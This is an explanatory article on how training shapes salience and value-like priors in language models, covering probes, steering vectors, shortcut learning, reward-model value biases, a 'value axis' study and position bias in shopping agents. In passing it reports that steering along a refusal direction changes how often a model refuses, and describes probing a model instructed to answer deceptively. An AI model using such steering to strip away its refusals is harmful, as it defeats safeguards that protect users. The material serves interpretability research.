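# How Learned Salience and Evaluative Priors Shape an AI System's Decisions, and Whether They Can Be Inspected

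## What are learned salience and evaluative priors?

Learned salience and evaluative priors are tendencies that an AI system acquires in training and that influence its choices before it reasons explicitly about them. The main example is a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters through many small corrections on examples. Engineers design the training procedure but do not write down what the network should react to or favour, so they have to find out afterwards what it does react to and favour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and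 what people understand of how they do it.

*Learned salience* is how strongly a feature of the input affects what a trained system computes next, whether or not that influence is warranted. An *evaluative prior* is a learned tendency to rate some kinds of options as better or worse, present before the system deliberates about the case at hand. *Deliberation* means explicit further computation about a choice. A game-playing program deliberates by searching ahead through possible moves, and a language model by writing a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before its answer.

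These are working definitions. Neither phrase has a fixed technical use, and the words in them have other uses. In psychology, something is salient if it draws attention without any decision to attend to it. In economics, salience theory holds that people overweight payoffs that stand out. In *Testing for Salience Effects in Choices under Risk*, Nielsen, Sebald and Sorensen (2025) tested the theory by changing how a payoff ratio looked to people dividing money between a risky and a safe investment, while keeping the economic consequences equivalent. Most other theories of choice predict that such a change won't affect their choices. Statisticians use *prior* for a probability held before seeing the evidence, but an evaluative prior need not be a probability.

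Research on people suggests that what happens before deliberation isn't always primitive. The philosopher Sebastian Watzl argues, with qualifications, that it is rational to attend to something merely because it stands out. His argument appears in *The Rationality of Salience*, a manuscript that the University of Oslo's *Publications* page still listed as in review in April 2026. An agent who had to weigh reasons before attending to anything would first have to attend to those reasons, and so could never start. This justifies only attending to the option that stands out, not preferring it. The usual account of evaluation attributes snap judgements to "model-free" learning, which stores how rewarding an option has been, and considered ones to "model-based" learning, which works out consequences from a picture of what leads to what. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) dispute this in *Model-based algorithms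 shape automatic evaluative processing*. Their participants grew a virtual piglet by choosing pinecones or seeds to run a feeding machine. Some then learned that food and water had swapped effects, or that the prize now went to the smallest pig, without trying either fuel again. On the Implicit Association Test, a speeded sorting task, the automatic preference for the formerly better fuel averaged 0.38 in the group that learned of no change and about 0.2 in the others. On a second measure, it was 0.21 against 0.03. Purely model-free values could not have changed without new experience of the fuels. Melnikoff and Kurdi leave open whether the mind runs its model on the spot or simulates outcomes beforehand and stores the results. Their findings don't directly establish anything about neural networks, but an instant response can evidently hold the product of a good deal of earlier computation.

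### A toy hiring model

Weight and value are easiest to tell apart in a toy example with invented numbers. A hiring model scores a candidate on two features, experience and a gap in the employment history. It gives the experience a value of +2 and the gap a value of −3, assigns each feature a weight, multiplies each value by its weight, and adds the results. Candidates who score above zero get an interview.

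| Version of the model | Experience (weight × value) | Career gap (weight × value) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 × 2 | 0.2 × −3 | +1.0 |
| Gap more salient | 0.4 × 2 | 0.6 × −3 | −1.0 |
| Gap rated worse | 0.8 × 2 | 0.2 × −9 | −0.2 |

Shifting the weights towards the gap changes salience and turns an interview into a rejection, although the model rates experience and gaps exactly as before. Restoring the original weights and lowering the gap's value to −9 also produces a rejection, but by changing the evaluative prior.

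It may not be possible to tell from the score alone which of these has happened. A weight of 0.2 on a value of −9 contributes −1.8, and so does a weight of 0.6 on a value of −3. If the weight of experience stays at 0.8 in both, the two models score every candidate identically. Telling them apart requires a change that affects only the weight or only the value. For instance, moving the gap from the last line of the application to the first might change its weight without changing its value.

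### Inside a transformer

The toy model has a labelled slot for each weight and value, but the language models that researchers have tested on hiring decisions have no such slots. Understanding why requires a rough idea of how these models work internally.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was there already. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vectors h after layer ℓ are

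h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

so at any depth they equal the initial vectors plus everything that the layers have added up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, and the numbers that the network computes along the way its *activations*. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations are new for every input. From the last layer's activations the model computes a score for each possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A chain of thought comes about in the same way, so each token of written reasoning becomes part of the input for whatever follows.

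Salience in the sense defined above can't simply be read from a model's attention pattern. For each position in the text, attention computes a set of weights over positions and then a weighted sum of vectors. This resembles the toy model's arithmetic mostly in name, because the vectors, which engineers call values, can carry any kind of content and have no built-in judgment of good or bad. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

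A vector of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to a *direction* in that space. To measure how strongly a concept is present, researchers multiply the activation vector h and the direction vector φ entry by entry and add up the results, written φ·h. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts that lie along curves or spread over several interacting subspaces. A related idea, which also remains a hypothesis for large models, is *superposition*, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly.

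A real network need not store weight and value separately. Training adjusts the network based on its outputs, and in the toy model the output depended only on the product of weight and value, so such training doesn't reward storing them separately. If superposition holds, features also share dimensions. A direction that represents career gaps could then overlap with one that represents unreliability, in which case representing the gap would already lower the network's rating of the candidate. Networks may still be able to keep a distinct representation of how good an option is, and experiments are needed to determine whether language models have one.

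### Probes and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while the model itself stays as it is. To look for career gaps, one would run a few hundred applications through the model, record the activations at one layer, label each application by whether it contains a gap, and fit a logistic regression:

P(gap) = σ(w·h + b)

The fitting procedure adjusts the numbers w and b, and σ maps any result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe predicts well on new applications, the property is *decodable* at that layer.

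A probe's accuracy needs a baseline, because a flexible enough classifier can fit meaningless patterns. Barez and colleagues describe one way to get one, which is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Yonatan Belinkov, points out a limitation that no baseline fixes, which is that researchers have to choose the property in advance. Researchers probing for career gaps will not find a prior against applicants from a particular town unless they also label the towns.

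Probes leave the computation alone. *Steering* interferes with it, by adding a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes in the opposite direction. The vector v is often the difference between two class means, calculated by averaging the activations over inputs that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over inputs that do not. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers took the mean activations on prompts a model refuses, subtracted the mean on matched prompts it answers, and found that intervening along the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused. The method does not need much data. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 positive and 50 negative samples, and adds the scaled vector at every step of generation.

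The same work also tests the weights w of a trained probe as the steering vector. These weights can point in a different direction from the difference between the class means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes cases where two classes overlap heavily along the line between their means and a linear classifier still separates them well. This can happen when two long, narrow clouds of points lie side by side, with one pushed forward a little. The line between their centres runs mostly lengthwise, where the clouds overlap, but a straight line drawn between the clouds separates them. So "the direction for X" can depend on the method used to find it. A successful steering experiment is also limited evidence about mechanism, because adding v can shift several features at once. Barez and colleagues accept it as evidence that a representation influences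 behaviour, but do not call it an explanation.

### Present, decodable, causal

The claim that a hiring model is biased against career gaps can mean different things. It may mean that the bias is *present*, so that something in the trained network carries it, whether or not anyone can locate it. It may mean that the bias is *decodable*, so that a probe can predict the model's tendency from its activations. The strongest version is that what the probe detected *causes* the model's choice, so that altering it would change who gets an interview. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

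*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that when a probe fails to find a property, the result is weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher looked. The tendency may be in another layer or take a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information recovered. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) built synthetic data in which one property was random noise, irrelevant to the network's task. Probes still recovered it well above chance because the network had encoded it incidentally. Something similar happens with task-relevant information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on the trials where the model answered incorrectly.

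*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that activations can affect a model's output even when probes decode the relevant information poorly, and that the reverse can also happen. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black rectangles in simple images, then copied activations from one run into another (activation patching) to see whether the count changed. In the middle layers, replacing an object's activations in a one-object image with the same object's activations from a two-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though probes could recover the total only poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes on the objects were more than 90 percent accurate, but copying the activations had no effect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by then the network has already moved the count to the position from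 which it computes its answer. The experiment used one small model and 20 pairs of artificial images, so it provides little evidence about how often this mismatch occurs elsewhere.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on a language model, Google's open Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged factual statements true or false under instructions to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They made two rankings of the features, one by how closely they lined up with a truth probe and one by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that were on both lists changed the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how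 many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6 percent of answers, and removing random features changed 1 percent.

The 27 percent figure is the best case. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2 percent for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only ones, the same order but a much smaller gap. Nearly all the changes also went in one direction. In a run of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and 4 went from "False" to "True", so removing the features pushed the model towards "False" without making it more truthful. A feature's causal effect on an answer therefore does not by itself prove that the feature means what its label says.

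An intervention that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. Researchers sometimes test a probe by deleting the direction it found and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the model never used the information, because a network can hold the same information in several places and reach the same answer in another way.

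## How does training produce them?

Language models are trained in stages. The first, *pretraining*, uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token of web pages, books and code, and after each batch an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant, usually by training it first on example answers and then on comparisons between answers. No stage directly sets how much weight a feature gets, so whatever salience and values the model ends up with are by-products of reducing an error.

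### Shortcuts

Researchers first studied these by-products in image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. Some networks relied on grass to recognise cows, and failed when the cow stood on a beach. Another network predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did much worse on scans from hospitals it had not seen. The review also describes a real counterpart to the toy hiring model. Amazon trained a tool on past hiring decisions, and the tool favoured men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the names of women's colleges also indicated gender.

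As a minimal example, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network classified new images with the same layout well, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Classifying by either shape or location gave the right answer for every training image, so nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule people had in mind.

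Why the network settles on the easier rule follows from the arithmetic of training. Take a classifier that outputs a score s for an image whose label y is +1 or −1. The standard training loss, called cross-entropy, is

loss = log(1 + exp(−y·s))

and the correction that an example contributes to each parameter is proportional to σ(−y·s). At the start s is near zero and this factor is 0.5. Suppose that an easy feature alone then pushes y·s up to 4 on most examples. The factor falls to 0.018, so any slower feature now gets about one twenty-eighth of the original signal from those examples. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) takes its title from this effect. It proves, for a simplified network with two interacting features, that making the stronger feature stronger lowers the network's final response to the weaker one.

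A neural network can rely entirely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore the rest. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. Their simplest feature needed one piece, and the complex ones needed several because positive and negative examples alternated in bands along a line. To see which features a trained network used, they scrambled either the simple feature or all the complex ones together across the test examples. With one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all fully predictive, scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, and scrambling the other 249 left it unchanged. Image networks did the same on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. They used only the digit, although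 one of them could reach 95.4 percent accuracy from the photographs alone.

The networks also relied on the simple feature when Shah and colleagues made it 95 percent predictive and left the complex features at 100 percent. They scored about 95 percent on new data, and reached 100 percent only when the researchers removed the simple feature before training. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes such cases with two quantities, a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) and its *availability* (how easily the network can extract it from the input), and finds that availability can outweigh predictivity. Learned salience depends on both. Whether people would consider a feature relevant matters only insofar as relevance makes it predictive.

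By the same arithmetic, the examples that a shortcut gets wrong can push a network to learn other features. A network that uses only a 95 percent reliable shortcut minimises its loss at a score of about 2.9. At that score, each exception pulls on the parameters 19 times as hard as an ordinary example, so the 5 percent of exceptions together pull as hard as the other 95 percent. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that in capable models this pull can grow strong enough to overcome the bias towards the simple feature. But the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment got at least 98 percent of their training examples right, so they seem to have memorised most of the exceptions without learning the feature that explained them.

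More data should make a model less likely to memorise. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, which minimises the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule fails to predict. In an invented example, a complex rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one, but saves a tenth of a bit per example, gives a shorter total once there are more than 10,000 examples. On this account, a larger dataset can rule out shortcuts if it contains cases where they fail. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that size alone would provide enough of these cases, because shortcuts often rely on real regularities, such as most cows standing on grass.

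### Shortcuts in language models

The loss in pretraining is the many-option version of the formula above, and several clues often point to the same token. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that the loss drops once a model captures any one of these clues, such as a familiar phrase, even if it has learned nothing about the meaning. The order in which models learn is consistent with this. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how models change during training, reviews evidence that language models first match the frequencies of single tokens and then those of adjacent pairs. Barez and colleagues likewise report that models learn more complex structure later. *Position* also notes another possible explanation: networks may simply learn common patterns first, and in natural data those happen to be simple.

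None of this shows that a finished language model still relies on shallow patterns. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested for one such pattern, a link between sentence structure and subject area. In their opening example, a model correctly answers "France" to the question "Where is Paris located?" It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but no meaning.

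For a controlled test, the researchers further trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 factual statements. Facts about each subject had their own sentence pattern, worded so neutrally that only its structure indicated the subject. For example, facts about countries took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". When the researchers then asked for the same facts using another subject's pattern, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 in the smallest model and from 0.94 to 0.40 in the largest, which has 13 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed at 0.90 or above when they kept the right pattern but replaced key words with their opposites.

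The drop in accuracy between patterns is better evidence that the models relied on sentence structure than their high accuracy on reversed wording, because a model that has memorised which country goes with which city might answer correctly however the sentence is worded. Structure alone had a limited effect, since the fine-tuned models' accuracy was at most 0.24 on random words in the right pattern. The researchers created the correlation in fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that a pretrained model readily learns such a shortcut, but not how many it learned in pretraining.

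Shaib and colleagues also tested models they hadn't trained, with mixed results. When they reworded sentiment questions with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in the task's own pattern and 0.48 in other patterns. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both conditions. On a second dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

### Preference training

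Pretraining makes some continuations more probable than others, which is already a kind of leaning. Post-training adds an explicit notion of better and worse. People, or other AI systems, compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developers turn the comparisons into scores. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a score r and that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

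Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, an advantage of 1 gives 73 percent, and an advantage of 2 gives 88 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

A *reward model* is a network that predicts these scores. Developers normally build one from an existing language model by replacing the part that scores next tokens with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the observed comparisons probable. The correction from each comparison is proportional to σ(r_rejected − r_chosen), so it fades once the network ranks the pair correctly. As with the image classifiers, training then does little to change whatever already gives the right ranking.

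Next, the developers train the language model itself to produce responses that score well. Maximising the score alone would push it towards strange text that exploits the reward model's errors, so they add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model:

maximise: average r(x,y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref the model as it was before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution has a simple form:

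π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing the expression for one response a by that for another response b gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r_a − r_b)/β)

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form, with the old model's probabilities as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. Suppose the old model gives response a 1 percent of the time and response b 99 percent of the time. To reach even odds, exp((r_a − r_b)/β) has to equal 99, so a needs a reward advantage of β·ln 99, or about 4.6β. To reach 99 percent, a needs twice that advantage.

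The required advantage depends on β. Suppose the scores fit the comparisons exactly. If β is 1, the required advantage is 4.6, which means raters must choose a over b 99 percent of the time just to bring the model to even odds. If β is 0.1, the required advantage is 0.46, and raters need to choose a only about 61 percent of the time. A small β lets modest preferences override a strong prior, but it also leaves the model freer to exploit mistakes in the reward. Real training only approximates the optimum that the formula describes, and a response that the old model almost never produces will rarely come up for scoring.

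Solving the same equation for the reward gives r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inserts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the extra term cancels. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### What reward models inherit

In these formulas, the prior comes from π_ref and the reward corrects it. The correction may not be independent, because the reward model is itself a converted language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models bring leanings of their own.

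The researchers started with exhaustive token search, a method from their earlier work. They give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and look at the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

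To test whether this pattern held more widely, Christian and colleagues took ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. Scoring full vocabularies 540 times would have taken a lot of compute, so they used word lists that psychologists had validated. The main list separates *agency*, which covers individual goals ("success", "skills"), from *communion*, which covers relationships ("love", "friends"). On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On negative questions the order reversed, as expected if the scores reflect value rather than familiarity with the words. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

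These preferences are relative, because both groups had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. The comparison also mixes several differences, including model size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion.

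The researchers then looked for the same split in the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They computed the log-probability that each model assigns to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the questions. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it existed before the models were trained on preferences.

They also applied the backwards form of the equation. Any two language models define an implicit reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second, and it is proportional to the difference in their log-probabilities. The raw difference is dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever output, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities p and q:

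score = ½(p + q)·(log q − log p)

As a check, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the score recovered all ten. When they applied the score to the change from Gemma to Llama on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second from last, above a formatting mark. The procedure was not set up to look for agency or communion. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they tried, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

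In a final, controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data, using either about 77,000 comparisons from one source or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. More data reduced the gap, and at around 100,000 comparisons it was largely gone. But reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than those built from Gemma, and the gap between them and the other two did not close with that much data. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve the language model's original abilities,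 which may have preserved its leanings too.

Because the data and settings were matched, it is hard to attribute the difference to anything except the starting model. Attributing it to pretraining is a slightly stronger claim. The controlled runs began from the instruction-following versions, so the link to pretraining depends on the log-probabilities, and Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and tokenisation as well as in the text they learned from. To find out which text produced a leaning, researchers would have to pretrain models on deliberately altered data. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers rarely do this at realistic scale because of the cost. They describe one exception, in which a team trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text, and the filtering removed knowledge that served as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities. That experiment tested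 knowledge, and values may respond differently to filtering.

The two factors in the KL formula are therefore not independent. If a developer builds both the assistant and the reward model from Gemma, π_ref and the reward r both lean more toward communion than they would with Llama. Lowering β weakens only the influence of π_ref. A later section discusses whether later training can remove such a prior permanently.

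### The value axis

The evidence so far has come from outputs, either scores or probabilities. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked instead at how preference training changes the activations of Qwen3-8B. They were looking for "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning how likely the current course of action is to succeed.

Jiang and colleagues needed text in which the model's prospects change at a known point, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations. In each, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. At some point the player discovers the criterion and gets every later paragraph right. The researchers took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the token that satisfies the criterion. They averaged Qwen's activations over the tokens after that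 point, subtracted the average over the tokens before it, and averaged the result over all conversations. The resulting direction, mostly taken from layer 21, is the value axis. It separated "after" tokens from "before" tokens with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria not used to construct it, meaning that a randomly chosen "after" token scored higher than a randomly chosen "before" token more than 95% of the time.

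The axis also tracked success outside the game. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, activations lay further along the axis when Qwen went on to call its answer correct. Their position on the axis dropped sharply just before Qwen wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Correct code also scored higher on the axis than the same code with bugs or shuffled lines.

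The researchers used steering to test whether the direction affects Qwen's behavior. Adding it to the activations made the model more likely to answer yes when asked whether a half-finished solution would turn out right, and subtracting it made yes less likely. When they asked whether the solution would be *incorrect*, the effects reversed, so the direction doesn't just promote the word "yes". Positive steering also reduced backtracking on the mathematics problems, and negative steering increased it. On programming tasks, positive steering produced shorter code with fewer comments, while negative steering produced long, rambling explanations. At least in Qwen, one direction affects both how sure the model sounds and how readily it reconsiders.

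In the experiment on preference training, Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to choose one particular word, such as "accordion", from lists of four or five when told to select the item that stands out the most. On 160 test prompts per model, the copies chose the trained word 88 percent of the time on average, up from 27 percent. The researchers then placed each option in turn in the assistant's answer and measured where its activations lay on the value axis. The trained word scored highest in 36.2 percent of trials, up from about chance (21 percent) before training.

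The shift is modest but probably real, since it went in the same direction for 44 of the 50 words. When the trained word appeared in ordinary sentences, its value rose roughly 25 times as much as that of the other 49 words, on which the model had received no preference training. Training ten models to *avoid* a word had a smaller, opposite effect, raising the share of trials in which that word scored lowest from 21.9 to 27.3 percent. DPO has no term for the value axis, so the change must be a side effect of training on choices.

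It does not show that the axis holds the preference. If the choices and the measurements come from the same prompts, as seems to be the case, in at least half of all trials a model chose the trained word even though another word scored higher on the axis. Most of the new preference must be somewhere else in the network.

The change along the value axis also appears too late to be a prior. For ten of the models, the researchers measured the trained word in the user's list, before the model had answered, and found that its score on the axis had barely changed (19.3 to 20.2 percent). Steering that position along the value axis didn't make the model choose the word more often either. On a related direction, which contrasts paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback, the trained word's score rose in the user's list as well. Steering an option along this second direction in the original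 Qwen raised how often the model picked it from 37.7 to 44.1 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is already doing, whereas the second direction is closer to how good an option is.

Confidence that arises after the fact can still affect a model's later output. The researchers asked 20 of the DPO models to solve unrelated programming problems, using the noun each had been trained to prefer, such as "keyboard", in the names of functions and variables. The models wrote fewer comments and shorter code, as they did under positive steering, while control words had no such effect. The resemblance to steering suggests that the effect came through the value axis, but the researchers didn't block the axis to confirm this.

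Jiang and colleagues ran about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, through Qwen before and after post-training. In the post-trained model, politically sensitive questions such as "is Taiwan China?" scored low on the axis and narrowly specified extraction tasks scored high, while the base model showed neither trend. Post-training may have created these differences, but the axis comes from the post-trained model, and the same direction need not mean the same thing in the base model. The study did not establish whether the axis forms in pretraining or later. Checkpoints saved during OLMo's training show more directly when valence begins to affect choice, and they appear below in the discussion of whether models represent how good an option is.

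## How does salience decide what a model takes into account?

Training leaves some parts of a model's input with more influence than others on what it computes next. Some of this weighting happens in attention, the step in each layer that carries information between positions in the text. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a vector called a *query*, and it computes another vector, a *key*, for that position and every earlier one. Training sets the parameters that produce both. If q and k_i have d numbers each, item i gets the score

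s_i = q·k_i / √d

and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

Three items with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first score to 3 changes the weights to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The other two items lose more than half their weight, although their scores haven't changed, because the weights always add up to 1. An extra item also takes weight from the others, even if it is useless. Adding a fourth item with a score of 2 to the original three cuts the first item's weight from about 0.67 to 0.40.

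Attention weight is only part of salience. The head multiplies each weight by a vector of content and adds up the results, so a small weight on a large vector can contribute more than a large weight on a small one. Suppose a later layer responds to one direction, and the three items have contents of 1, 1 and 20 along it. With the original weights they contribute 0.67, 0.24 and 1.8, so the item with the least attention has the most influence. Later layers can also amplify a head's output, cancel it or ignore it, as the last layers of Huang and Chang's counting network seemed to do.

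A fuller measure of an item's influence would be how much the output changes when the item changes, counting every route through the layers. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) derives how this influence propagates back from an output to earlier positions in an idealised transformer. Under certain conditions, the beginning and end of a text have more influence than the middle in this transformer. The work is purely theoretical, and most of what researchers know about salience in real models comes from the models' behaviour.

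### What models keep in a short summary

A strict word limit forces a model to leave things out of a summary, and what it keeps is a clue to what it treats as important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this to study 13 models, from OLMo and Llama 2 to GPT-4o. The models summarised 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts, each in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers chose unusual summarising tasks because training data contains few ready-made summaries of this kind.

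They then traced which questions each summary could still answer. GPT-4o proposed questions that suit most documents of a type, such as what the main intervention in a trial was. After merging paraphrases, the researchers had between 10 and 21 questions per dataset. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims, and another model checked which claims followed from the summary:

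answerability = claims the summary supports / claims in the full answer

A question that remains answerable at 10 words counts as more salient than one that becomes answerable only at 200.

Even the 10-word summaries of clinical trial abstracts usually covered the study's focus and the condition treated. Study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A topic's frequency did not by itself explain its rank. Only 26 percent of the abstracts addressed adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts consistently mentioned them.

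The models largely shared these priorities. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families, and newer and larger models agreed more with GPT-4o mini. Each model's rankings of the questions had an average correlation of 0.98 across repeated runs. This is partly because averaging over a hundred or more documents makes almost any ranking stable, and even a baseline that summarised at random scored 0.92. Agreement on individual claims is a stricter measure, and between runs of the same model it was about 0.75 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

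To compare the models with people, the researchers asked 18 specialists to rate each question's importance from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 70B's summaries matched these ratings best, with an average correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.22 for the random baseline. All three physicians gave a trial's statistical results a 5, while the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5. The physicians rated implications and future recommendations 2.0 on average, while the summaries implied 4.6.

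Some of the gap reflects disagreement among the specialists, whose ratings correlated with each other at only 0.16 in astrophysics. For meetings, the specialists' ratings correlated with each other at 0.60, and several models matched them about as closely, at 0.51 to 0.59. The results for clinical trials are better evidence of a real difference, since the specialists correlated with each other at 0.46 and the main models correlated with them at only 0.24 to 0.34. But people may also write summaries that don't match their own ratings, and the study didn't test this.

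The models could not reliably report the order of priority in their own summaries. When the researchers asked them to rate the same questions directly, the ratings correlated with the summaries at between 0.12 (OLMo) and 0.56 (GPT-4o mini). Unstable ratings explain some of this mismatch, but probably not all of it, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.76 from one run to the next but only 0.50 with its summaries. GPT-4o's ratings were also closer to the specialists' ratings (0.53) than its summaries were (0.25).

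### The order of options

The summaries show what models prioritise, but the researchers did not manipulate anything, so a topic may be missing because it had little influence or because it counted as unimportant. To show that prominence itself changes a decision, researchers need to change how prominent something is while keeping its relevance the same. The simplest way is to reorder the options.

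Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shop on a mock website that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and independently randomised prices, ratings, review counts and badges, in 500 layouts for each of eight product categories. All three models favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. From a fitted statistical model, they estimate that if all eight products were identical, Claude would pick the one at the bottom right 4.5 percent of the time and one in the middle of the top row 23 to 27 percent of the time. With Claude or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller who moved up a row could roughly double the price without losing sales. The position effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list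 instead of a web page, and telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced them.

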